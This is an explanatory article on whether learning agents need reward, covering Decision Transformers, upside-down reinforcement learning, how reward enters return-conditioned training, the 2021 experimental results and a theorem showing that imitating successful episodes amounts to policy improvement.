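# Whether learning agents need reward: Decision Transformers and the dispute over return-conditioned and reward-driven learning

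## The question and the terms it depends on

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from a reward, a number that scores the results of its actions. Most methods change the system's behaviour to raise the total reward. A Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, instead learns to predict the next action in past episodes that ended with a given total, and its operator then specifies a high total. Some researchers take this as a sign that agents can learn good behaviour without being driven by reward. Others reply that reward is still present elsewhere in the procedure, or cite brains as evidence that it is indispensable.

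Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), point out that reinforcement learning with deep neural networks has beaten human champions at Go, but its results are sensitive to settings and hard to replicate. Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples paired with correct answers, tends to be stable and to improve with more data and computation. If agents could learn to act through a kind of supervised learning, their training might have the same advantages. Some people who work on AI safety also hope that a system that has learned to reproduce both poor and good outcomes, and is given a high target only when in use, might be safer than one whose whole training pushed it towards reward.

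*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise the reward an agent receives in its environment. The hypothesis is that reward is sufficient, which leaves open whether something else would be too.

### A robot in a corridor

A simple example is a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. The robot is the agent, the thing that acts. Its state is its situation, here the number of its cell, and its possible actions are moving left and moving right. If it tries to move left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays where it is.

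After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The reward is −1 for an ordinary move and 9 for the move that reaches the charger (−1 for the move plus 10 for arriving). An episode, one run from start to finish, ends at the charger or after ten moves. Schmidhuber (2019) uses a similar example in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, where a robot with a nearly empty battery has to reach its charging station quickly without painful collisions.

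The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. From cell 2 the direct route takes three moves and has a return of −1 − 1 + 9 = 7. The return-to-go is the sum from the present step to the end of the episode, so on this route it is 7 at the start, 8 after one move and 9 after two. (Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The corridor needs none.)

A policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which an agent chooses an action in a given state. Always moving right is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every cell to choose a direction. A value function is a learned estimate of the return an agent can expect from a state, or from an action in that state, under a given policy. If the robot always moves right, the value of cell 2 is 7. If it moves left once from cell 2 and always right after that, its expected return is 5. Both first moves have the same immediate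 reward, −1, but different values. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confusing reward with value as one of the subject's practical pitfalls.

How does the robot come by its estimates? In temporal-difference (TD) learning it corrects each estimate towards the reward received plus the next estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state, r the reward received between them, and α a small number that sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimates are 4 for cell 3 and 6 for cell 4, and the robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4. The reward plus the next estimate is −1 + 6 = 5, so the estimate for cell 3 rises from 4 towards 5. The quantity in brackets, here 5 − 4 = 1, is the reward prediction error. The argument from the brain is also based on this error. Over many episodes the effect of the charger spreads backwards, cell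 by cell, and the robot can then choose whichever action has the higher estimated value.

This procedure's weakness is that it corrects estimates with other estimates. When a neural network stores the estimates and the data came from a policy other than the one being learned, errors can compound and training can become unstable. Researchers call the combination of these three conditions the deadly triad, and one of the main attractions of the alternatives is that they avoid it.

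A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, by estimating which direction of change in the policy's adjustable numbers would raise the expected return and moving them that way. In the corridor, it makes the moves from an episode with return 7 more probable relative to those from an episode with return −10. According to *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), most current algorithms compute a policy gradient, fit a value function, or do both. Below, "reward-driven learning" means training that changes the policy to raise expected return, by either method.

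In online learning the robot acts, learns from what happened, and acts again. In offline learning it has only a fixed set of recorded episodes and makes no new trials. Suppose the record holds three episodes, all starting in cell 2:

| Episode | Moves | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, right | 7 |
| B | left, then right four times | 5 |
| C | left ten times | −10 |

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions without using reward. In this record, the robot is in cell 2 four times (two of them in episode B) and moves right twice, so the cloned policy moves right from there half the time. It does worse in cell 1, where nine of the ten recorded moves are bumps against the wall.

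*When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to learn from recorded behaviour: behaviour cloning, a value-function method and the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer is an example of return-conditioned learning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action given the return that followed, and then gives it a high return as input when it has to act.

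### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

Supervised learning needs the right answer for each example, which reward does not provide. The robot can learn from a return of 5 how episode B turned out, but not which moves would have been better. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the difference between evaluation signals and error signals. It cites Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich, who considered in 2004 whether one could turn a reinforcement learning problem completely into a supervised one and concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this."

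Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber proposed and Srivastava and colleagues put into practice, avoids the difficulty by changing what counts as a correct answer. Episode B is a poor example of how to reach the charger quickly, but it correctly shows how to earn exactly 5 in five moves. The trainer can work out which command of the form "obtain this much reward in this much time" any past episode fulfilled, then use the episode as a correct response to that command. This kind of relabelling dates back to 1993 work on agents that learn to reach goals.

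What the agent learns is a behaviour function. It takes a state, a desired return and a desired number of steps, and gives a probability for each action. With few states and actions, Srivastava and colleagues obtain it by counting:

B(a, s, dʳ, dʰ) = Nᵃ(s, dʳ, dʰ) / N(s, dʳ, dʰ)

N is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s and earn dʳ in dʰ steps, and Nᵃ is the number of those that begin with action a. In the corridor, three routes from cell 2 earn 5 in five moves, and one of them begins with a move left. If the record held each route once, the command "earn 5 in five moves" would give left a probability of one third. A neural network replaces the counting when there are too many situations to count or when the record does not yet contain the desired return. The method's name refers to swapping the input and output of an action-value function, which takes an action and gives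 an expected return. A behaviour function takes a desired return and gives an action.

Schmidhuber writes that the method does "not even try to modify any weights with the objective of increasing reward". Srivastava and colleagues still steered their working version towards high returns. They trained their agents online, kept only the best episodes seen so far, and drew the return for each new command from a range between the mean return of the very best episodes and one standard deviation above it. They say the method does not formally maximise expected return, but that these additions guide it towards commands for higher returns.

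Kumar and colleagues arrived at nearly the same algorithm at about the same time, but they derived it from reward maximisation. They look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay close to the policy that collected the data. Their solution is to imitate past episodes at each level of return and shift the requested returns upwards. Schmidhuber presents this kind of imitation as a departure from reward maximisation, but Kumar and colleagues use it as one part of a method for maximising reward. The more effective of their two variants also replaces the return with the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the agent could expect from that state. Computing the advantage requires a value function.

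These were mainly methods for online learning. In 2021 Chen and colleagues applied the idea to offline learning with the Decision Transformer. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to take in the history of the episode as well as the present state. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, says upside-down reinforcement learning has had the most success when transformers are combined with recorded data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues named the whole family return-conditioned supervised learning. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) revises how the return-to-go enters the network and gives it two functions, to distinguish good episodes from bad ones in training and to set an adjustable target in use.

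That target need not be the maximum. A video game may need an opponent of middling skill, and *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* studies this kind of control. Srivastava and colleagues had already trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and asked it for a range of returns. The requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, although some of their other agents failed to produce very low returns on request.

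### Three versions of the claim

The claim that agents can learn without reward can mean at least three things. Here, an evaluative signal is anything that marks some outcomes as better than others: a reward, a success label, a chosen goal, or a filter on the data.

- The weak claim is that good behaviour can be learned without reward maximisation. No step of training changes the policy so as to raise expected return. Rewards may still appear in the data.
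- The middle claim is that good behaviour can be learned without reward maximisation and without reward labels. The data contain no rewards or returns, though a person may still choose a goal or pick out good examples.
- The strong claim is that good behaviour can be learned without any evaluative signal at all.

The corridor robot shows how much these differ. A network learns from episodes A, B and C to predict each move from the robot's cell and the step's return-to-go label. Training pushes it to reproduce the bumping of episode C under the label −10 as faithfully as the direct route under the label 7, and nothing in training raises expected return. If the robot then starts in cell 2 with a requested return of 7, it moves right, because episode A has the label 7 there and moves right next, as does episode B when it comes back through cell 2 after its detour. Each move has a reward of −1,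 so the request rises to 8 and then 9, and the robot reaches the charger by the shortest route.

This robot meets the condition of the weak claim but not those of the other two, because the labels that separate good moves from bad ones are sums of rewards. Without these labels, the method is just behaviour cloning, which misses the charger in more than a third of its episodes.

We can erase the rewards and keep good behaviour by labelling each step with the cell where its episode ended, then asking the robot to end in cell 5. Episodes A and B ended there, and two of their three moves from cell 2 are to the right. The robot occasionally takes a detour but almost always reaches cell 5. It has no reward labels, so it meets the condition of the middle claim. It still fails the condition of the strong claim, because somebody chose cell 5 as the goal.

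| How the robot learns | Request | Chance of moving right from cell 2 | Maximises reward? | Uses reward labels? | Uses any evaluative signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | none | 1, once the estimates settle | yes | yes | yes |
| Prediction given return-to-go | earn 7 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Prediction given final cell | end in cell 5 | 2/3 | no | no | yes |
| Cloning of all episodes | none | 1/2 | no | no | no |

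Cloning would do much better on a record made by a skilled driver who always went straight to the charger. People who agree about every line of the algorithm can still disagree about whether choosing that driver filters the data and so provides an evaluative signal.

Much of the wider disagreement arises because people move between the three claims. Showing that a Decision Transformer performs well without a value function or a policy gradient supports the weak claim, but people who show this may then speak as though reward played no part at all. The fact that the training data are full of rewards is a good objection to that larger conclusion, but not to the weak claim. Sutton's objection to language models, made in an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), bears on the strong claim. He holds that one can check knowledge about how to act where there is a definition of the right thing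 to do, and that large language models have no "ground truth". The robot that receives a request for 7 has such a definition in the returns attached to its record, even though it doesn't maximise anything.

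## How a Decision Transformer learns and where reward enters

The corridor robot chose each move based on its cell and a return-to-go label. A Decision Transformer works the same way but takes a longer input, the recent history of the episode. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested it on recordings from Atari video games, simulated walking robots and a small puzzle.

### Turning a recorded episode into a training example

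The trainer labels every step of a recorded episode with its return-to-go. The episode then becomes one long sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T, where R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ the state, aₜ the recorded action, rₜ the reward for it and T the last step. Episode A, the direct route from cell 2, becomes "7, cell 2, right, 8, cell 3, right, 9, cell 4, right". The sequence omits the rewards, but subtracting each return-to-go from the one before it recovers them (7 − 8 = −1).

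Three small network layers, one each for returns, states and actions, turn the entries into vectors of equal length, called tokens. The model adds a learned vector for the step's number to each of that step's three tokens. The transformer takes in the last K steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for the walking robots, 30 for most of the games and 50 for Pong.

At each position in the sequence, a transformer uses attention to compute a weighted mix of information from other positions. A causal mask removes all later positions from the mix. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this essential, because a model with access to future actions during training would not have to predict them. The network predicts aₜ at the position of sₜ, where it has the current return-to-go and state but not yet the action.

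The return-to-go gives the network some information about the future despite the mask. It is the sum of the rewards that the recorded agent received after acting, and it comes before the action it helps to predict. The network therefore learns which actions went with which outcomes.

Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable. For a choice among separate actions, such as left and right, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) over K steps is

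L = −(1/K) Σₜ ln π(aₜ | R̂₁, …, R̂ₜ, s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the network gives to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action. The same network could also learn to predict the next state and the next return-to-go, but Chen and colleagues found that this did not improve performance. Their loss covers actions alone.

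Suppose a half-trained network gives the three moves to the right in episode A probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their average is 0.34. In episode C, the robot spends ten moves getting nowhere, and its first move is to the left. If the network gives that move a probability of 0.5 under the label −10, the term is again 0.69, because the loss gives errors on the worst episode the same weight as errors on the best one.

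The simplest policy gradient method has a very similar formula:

L = −Σₜ R̂ₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here the return multiplies each term. Training raises the probability of the moves in episode A with a weight of 7 or more and lowers the probability of the first move in episode C with a weight of 10. A Decision Transformer takes the return as an input instead of using it as a weight.

### Acting with a target return

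To use the trained network, the operator puts a target return in the place of the first label. The network takes in the target and the starting state and gives an action. The environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next prediction:

R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − rₜ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the target as a "remaining-budget signal". In the corridor, the episode that starts from cell 2 with a target of 7 runs as follows.

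| Step | Target | Cell | Action | Reward | Target after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | right | −1 | 7 − (−1) = 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | right | −1 | 8 − (−1) = 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | right | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

In a game that awards points, the target falls instead of rising. Chen and colleagues set an initial target of 90 for Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, so breaking a brick worth one point would lower the target to 89.

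The subtraction keeps the target consistent with the training labels. Without it, the robot would reach cell 3 with a target of 7, a pairing that appears nowhere in the record. The network would then have to extrapolate from the most similar steps.

The same trained network will also produce a mediocre episode if the operator sets a lower target. With a target of 5 in cell 2, the only matching step in the record is the first step of episode B, so the robot moves left. The target rises to 6, the robot moves right from cell 1, and it is back in cell 2 with a target of 7. It then takes the direct route and finishes with a return of 5. With a target of −10, it goes to the wall and stays there.

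Someone therefore has to choose the target, and getting it roughly right takes some knowledge of the reward scale. Chen and colleagues used a target close to the best return in the recorded data for Breakout and Pong, and about five times the best for two other Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest. For two of the walking robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, they used 3,600 and 6,000. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, used 7,200 and 12,000. They explain that the usual practice is to start above the highest return possible in theory, but that a target much too high or much too low makes the agent worse. A later section covers what goes wrong in such cases.

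### The places where reward enters

The algorithm uses reward at three points:

- Before training, the trainer adds up the recorded rewards to make the return-to-go labels.
- Before each episode, the operator chooses a target return, and so decides which of the recorded kinds of behaviour to call up.
- During the episode, the program subtracts each reward from the target, which means that the agent needs a working reward signal in use as well as in training.

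Reward enters a Decision Transformer's loss only as part of the input. Multiplying every reward in the corridor record by −1 gives the direct route a return of −7 and the ten wasted moves a return of 10. A network trained on this reversed record learns the same associations under different labels and can reach the same loss as before. A TD learner trained on it would learn to avoid the charger, because it is trained to maximize return. In a Decision Transformer, only the target specifies which outcome is preferred.

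Chen and colleagues see a practical advantage in this. A method that chooses actions by maximising a learned value function tends to pick the ones whose value it has overestimated, so offline TD methods usually include a safeguard against unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues argue that a Decision Transformer can do without this safeguard because it does not maximise a learned function.

In a comparison with earlier supervised methods such as upside-down reinforcement learning, they also write that sequence modelling "enables behavior modeling even without access to the reward", and they draw a parallel with models of language and images. If the trainer removes the return tokens, the transformer can still learn to predict what the recorded agents did next, just as a language model can learn to continue both good and bad prose. Out of context, the phrase could be mistaken for the middle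 or even the strong claim.

This is behaviour cloning again, which models behaviour but does not identify which behaviour is good. For the robot to reach the charger reliably, someone still has to specify which of the modelled behaviours it should produce. In the 2021 paper, the return specifies this, so the phrase is not evidence for the middle or the strong claim.

Reward also enters earlier, when the data is made. The Atari recordings came from the training of a DQN agent, which learns by TD, and the walking data came from agents that were also trained with reward. A Decision Transformer trained on these recordings does not maximise reward itself, but it copies agents that did. The puzzle, described below, is the exception, because its episodes came from random moves.

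The target return is useful only if changing it changes the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues plotted the requested returns against those obtained and found a high correlation on every task, with an almost perfect match on HalfCheetah. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several later variants of the Decision Transformer in the same way, with 30 episodes for each target, and found a large gap between requested and obtained returns. On HalfCheetah, the target had almost no effect. The findings may differ because Chen and colleagues made their plot with data from many stages of an agent's training, which cover a wide range of returns. When all the recorded episodes have similar returns, a network can predict the actions well while ignoring the return label, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

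Yang and Zhang's remedy is to train a Q-function (a value function for actions) by TD learning on the recorded rewards, and to add a penalty to the loss whenever a higher target leads the network to an action with a lower estimated value. They prove that, with a fixed Q-function and data that cover every action, the network's choice approaches the highest-valued action as the target grows without limit. This version follows its target much more closely, but it no longer counts as evidence for the weak claim, because reward is now in the loss and at high targets the method comes close to ordinary value maximisation.

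### What the 2021 experiments found

The main baseline in the 2021 comparisons was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a TD method for offline learning that keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the data. Chen and colleagues took CQL's scores on the games and walking tasks from earlier papers. They ran behaviour cloning themselves, along with percentile behaviour cloning, a variant that copies only the episodes with the highest returns.

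| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning of everything | Cloning of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 random episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |
| Hopper, reward paid at the end | 107.3 | 9.0 | 59.9 | 102.6 |

Atari scores are scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a professional gets 100. The training data were 500,000 steps, 1% of what the DQN agent had recorded. The Decision Transformer did well on Breakout, though its scores varied a lot across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 97.5. On Qbert it scored about a seventh as high as CQL and no better than behavior cloning. All the methods did badly on Seaquest.

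The Decision Transformer performed much worse without the history in its input. When Chen and colleagues cut the context to a single step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that the recordings mix the behaviour of many policies, and that the previous steps allow the transformer to identify which policy it is continuing.

The walking tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data in which an expert scores 100. They use three simulated bodies, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, each with three sets of recordings: one from a half-trained agent, one from that agent's whole training history, and one with expert episodes mixed in. Across the nine combinations, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9. Chen and colleagues report an average of 46.4 for behaviour cloning, but their nine scores average 47.7. They seem to have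 swapped the nine-score average with the one that includes Reacher, an arm-reaching task they added.

Reacher has also caused confusion in comparisons with CQL. With Reacher included, the Decision Transformer averages 69.2 and CQL 54.2. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares the Decision Transformer's 74.7 without Reacher to CQL's 54.2 with it. This gives the Decision Transformer a lead of 20.5 points, nearly double its 10.8-point lead when both averages exclude Reacher. Later figures from Wang and colleagues reverse the lead on the same nine combinations, with CQL at 80.6 and the Decision Transformer at 76.2.

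Percentile cloning did surprisingly well on the walking tasks. Over the eight recordings without expert episodes (Reacher included), cloning the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7, within two points of the Decision Transformer, while cloning all of it averaged 39.5. The gap between the two kinds of cloning was widest where the recordings were most mixed. On Hopper's training history, for example, cloning everything scored 27.6, cloning the best tenth 70.6, and the Decision Transformer 82.7.

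Filtering hurt performance on Atari. On Breakout, cloning the best tenth of the data scored 28.5, while cloning all of it scored 138.9. A tenth of 500,000 steps is apparently too little data to learn a video game. A Decision Transformer keeps the poor episodes and can learn from them how the game works, using the return label to distinguish their behaviour from that of the good episodes. A later section explains why this kind of imitation improves a policy.

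### What the reward label contributes

The Key-to-Door puzzle isolates the effect of the label better than the other tasks. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks up the key and reaches the door, and otherwise gets nothing. The 10,000 training episodes were all random walks. A random policy succeeds 3.1% of the time, so if the recorded walks succeeded about as often, roughly 300 of them earned the reward.

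Cloning all 10,000 episodes gave a success rate of 1.6%, as expected from a faithful copy of random behaviour, while cloning only the successful episodes gave 95.1%. Both policies learned by copying actions from the same record, with no value function or policy gradient. The difference of more than 93 percentage points came from using one bit of information per episode, whether it had ended in reward.

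The Decision Transformer scored 94.6%, about the same as cloning the successes. It received the same bit as an input rather than using it to discard episodes. With only 1,000 random episodes, the two were again close, at 71.8% and 69.9%. On this puzzle, it made little difference whether the reward label served as an input or as a filter. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn to act well without maximising reward. It is also evidence against calling this learning without reward, because the version without reward information failed almost completely.

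CQL did have the reward and reached only 13.3%. To learn that picking up the key is worthwhile, a TD method has to pass value back from the door through every step in the empty room, and errors can build up. The return-to-go label links the first step directly to the outcome.

For this puzzle, Chen and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the return as well as the action. Its estimate of success changed when the agent picked up the key or left the room without it, and its attention concentrated on the key and the door. The transformer had thus learned a value function by ordinary prediction, without TD learning. The standard Decision Transformer doesn't use such an estimate to choose its actions.

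The delayed-reward experiment tested the same difference on a walking task. The researchers took the Hopper recordings and moved each episode's whole return to its last step, leaving every other reward at zero. In the corridor, this would change the labels of episode A from 7, 8, 9 to 7, 7, 7. On the recordings with expert episodes mixed in, delaying the rewards barely changed the Decision Transformer's score, from 107.6 to 107.3, while CQL's fell from 111.0 to 9.0. On the recordings of a whole training history, the Decision Transformer's score fell from 82.7 to 78.5 and CQL's from 48.6 to 2.0.

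Delay probably explains only part of CQL's poor result. The final reward is a sum over the whole episode, and CQL had to predict it from the robot's position and speed at the last step, which don't determine it. The result still shows that a return-conditioned method can work with one score per episode, which is often all that a person can supply. Percentile cloning also needs only that score, and it reached 102.6.

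### How the return enters the network

The 2021 design includes a return-to-go token at every step, so the network receives the current target and all the recent ones. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, a 2026 paper from a group at Peking University, argues that only the latest return-to-go matters for the action.

Their argument uses the fact that neighbouring labels differ by a reward. When the robot reaches cell 3, the sequence contains the returns-to-go 7 and 8. This is the same information as the latest return-to-go, 8, together with the reward just received, −1. The 8 concerns the future and can guide the next move. The −1 concerns the past, and a robot that has its own states and actions on record already has what it needs to know about the past. In the standard mathematical model of such problems, past rewards add nothing to what the agent's observations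 and actions reveal about its situation. The policy can then be written

π(aₜ | R̂ₜ, oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where k is the number of steps in the context and o stands for an observation, which may show only part of the state.

The group's Decoupled Decision Transformer leaves returns out of the sequence, so the transformer processes only observations and actions. The latest return-to-go then rescales and shifts its output just before the final layer predicts the action. The average score over the nine D4RL combinations rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Nearly half of the total gain came from one set of recordings, made with Hopper's half-trained agent, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

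The researchers attribute the gain to removing redundant returns, but one of their own tests suggests otherwise. When they kept the original design and masked every return-to-go except the latest, the average was 75.3, compared with 75.0 without the mask. The older returns were therefore unnecessary on these tasks, as the theory predicts, but they did little harm. Most of the gain must come from how the latest return enters the network. A transformer can easily give it little weight when it is one token among 60, but less easily when it acts directly on the output.

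The same group qualified the finding a few months later. Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* tested the method on Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand uses a pen, a hammer or a door. Rewards there can jump after a tiny change in the state, and the method worked poorly. Combining the whole run of recent returns with the states before the transformer processed them worked better. This approach averaged 53.1 over six sets of recordings, against 32.2 for the original Decision Transformer. The 53.1 uses the best variant for each set, while the best single variant averaged 48.3. The approach also shortens the sequence by a third, which reduces the theoretical computation for attention to four ninths of what it was, not counting the added component.

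Their explanation is that the agent can infer from a sudden jump in reward that something important has happened, such as the hammer striking the nail, when the state barely reflects it. They did not test this by masking the older returns on Adroit, so it remains a plausible explanation of the scores. If it is right, reward also serves on such tasks as an observation of what has just happened.

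## Why imitating successful episodes improves behaviour

On the Key-to-Door puzzle, copying only the successful random episodes gave a far better policy than copying all of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, explains the improvement and shows how close this kind of imitation comes to maximising reward.

### How a request reweights the recorded behaviour

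Call the policy that produced the recordings the data policy, π₀. In state s it takes action a with probability π₀(a | s), and a return-to-go of g then follows with probability P(g | s, a). The product is the probability of both. Dividing it by P(g | s), the overall probability of earning g from that state, gives the probability of the action among the episodes that earned g:

π(a | s, g) = π₀(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

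Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned training learns this policy given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. The divisor is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The requested return changes the policy through the middle term, which raises the probability of actions that often led to that return.

We can check this with the corridor record. From cell 2, the robot moved right twice, with a return-to-go of 7 each time, and left twice, with returns-to-go of 5 and −10. For a requested return of 7, the probability of moving right is therefore ½ × 1 / ½ = 1. For a requested return of 5, the probability of moving left is ½ × ½ / ¼ = 1.

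If the data policy never takes a particular action in some state, π₀ is zero for that action, and so the product is zero whatever return is requested. Conditioning can only shift probability among actions the data policy already takes in that state.

The formula becomes simpler when episodes end in either success or failure, with a reward of 1 or 0. The chance of success after an action is then the action's value, Q(s, a), and the average chance of success from the state is the state's value, V(s). A request for success gives

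π₁(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. The learner never estimates Q or V, but both affect what it learns through how often each action appears among the successes.

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that succeed with probability 0.2 and 0.6, and the policy that collected the data tried them equally often. In 1,000 trials, the worse action succeeds about 100 times and the better one about 300 times. A policy that imitates the 400 successes therefore picks the better action 75% of the time. Its success rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50, up from 0.40.

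The agent can now collect new trials with the improved policy and imitate the successes again. Each round triples the odds of choosing the better action, because that action succeeds three times as often.

| Rounds of imitation | Chance of the better action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 0.586 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.595 |

The size of each gain follows from the formula. The new success rate is the average of Q under the new weights, which equals the old average of Q² divided by V. Subtracting the old success rate leaves

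gain = (average of Q² − V²) / V = Var(Q) / V

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success chances across the data policy's actions. In the first round the variance is 0.04 and V is 0.4, so the gain is 0.1. In the second round they are 0.03 and 0.5, and the gain is 0.06. A variance is never negative, so exact imitation of successes cannot make this agent worse.

Episodes with many steps can gain much more, because the reweighting happens at every step. If actions have fixed results, the value of an action is the value of the state it leads to. The factors along a successful episode are then V(s₂)/V(s₁), V(s₃)/V(s₂) and so on, up to 1 divided by the value of the last state before success. The intermediate values cancel, so the episode becomes 1/V(s₁) times as likely as before, while failed episodes drop to probability zero.

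Imitating successful episodes accounts for the Key-to-Door result, provided that each move in the puzzle has a fixed outcome and the agent's input shows whether it has the key. Random walks succeeded 3.1% of the time, so exact imitation of the successful walks would make each successful route about 32 times as likely and raise the success rate to 100%. The measured rate was 95.1% because the network had only a few hundred successes to learn from.

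The two-action agent does not improve as sharply, because much of its outcome depends on chance. Some of its successes come from lucky trials of the worse action, and copying that action does not reproduce the luck.

### The optimisation problem behind the imitation

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, extends this analysis to episodes of any length. He proves that the policy π₁ is the exact solution to an optimisation problem, although nobody who trains it has to write that problem down. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

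- Every episode ends in success or failure.
- The data policy's choices depend only on the current state. If the recordings mix several agents, the state has to include the history.
- Success is possible from every state, however unlikely.
- The new policy matches the successes exactly, with no error from limited data or an imperfect network.

The quantity that π₁ maximises is an estimate of improvement. It measures how much better the new policy's actions are than the old policy's average, in the states that the old policy visits. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because a new policy may visit different states. Trust-region methods, a family of policy gradient algorithms, therefore maximise such an estimate under a limit on how far the policy may move. Russo shows that imitating successes does the same, with distance measured by the chi-squared divergence:

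χ² = Σₐ (π₁(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

The limit is a quantity he calls action-influence, Var(Q)/V², averaged over the states in successful episodes. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the chance of success. At every state, the action-influence equals both the relative improvement from the new policy's next action and the chi-squared distance the policy moves. In the two-action example, the success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, a relative gain of 0.25. The distance is 0.25²/0.5 + 0.25²/0.5 = 0.25, and the action-influence is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

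The new policy's chance of success from any state is therefore at least as high as the old one's. The theorem shows that no other policy within a set distance of the old one scores better on the estimate. That distance is simply how far imitation happens to move the policy, so the theorem does not show that the size of the move is sensible.

That distance can be very small. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After one round of imitation, the agent picks the better action 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. In the first example, the agent took two rounds to pick the better action 90% of the time, but here it would take 110. A learner that estimated the two values from enough data could switch to the better action at once.

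Rare actions also become more likely only slowly. Suppose an action always succeeds but the data policy takes it only 1% of the time, while the alternatives succeed 10% of the time. One round of imitation raises its share to about 9%. The chi-squared distance has the old probability in its denominator, so shifting probability towards rare actions quickly reaches the limit on that distance.

Russo calls this excessive caution and argues that it is a comparatively safe way to fail, because an operator can detect it. If the new policy hardly differs from the old one, it has hardly improved. The operator can measure the difference without running new trials, using only the two policies' action probabilities in the states recorded during successful episodes.

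He also bounds the effect of imperfect imitation. When actions have fixed results, the trained network's success rate differs from that of exact imitation by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the network's excess loss per episode. An excess of 0.02 could change the success rate by up to 0.1. A real network is therefore less certain to improve, especially where the expected gain is small.

### The case for calling it reward-driven learning

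The theorem gives critics of the weak claim a strong argument. If imitating successes solves a reward maximisation problem, then perhaps it is reward-driven learning in another form. The gradients support them. Write ρ for the policy's success rate and R for the reward of an episode, 1 or 0. The imitation loss is the average of −Σₜ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) over successful episodes. Averaging over the successes is the same as multiplying by R, averaging over all episodes and dividing by ρ. The direction in which training moves the policy's adjustable numbers θ is therefore

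−∇(imitation loss) = (1/ρ) × average of [ R × Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = (1/ρ) × ∇ρ

The last expression is the gradient of the success rate, scaled by a positive number. The middle expression is the formula for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. Russo shows that an agent is running REINFORCE with a different step size if it repeatedly collects new episodes and takes one small step towards imitating the successful ones. The weak claim is false for this procedure when rewards are success-or-failure and the data is fresh, because each step changes the policy in the direction that raises expected return.

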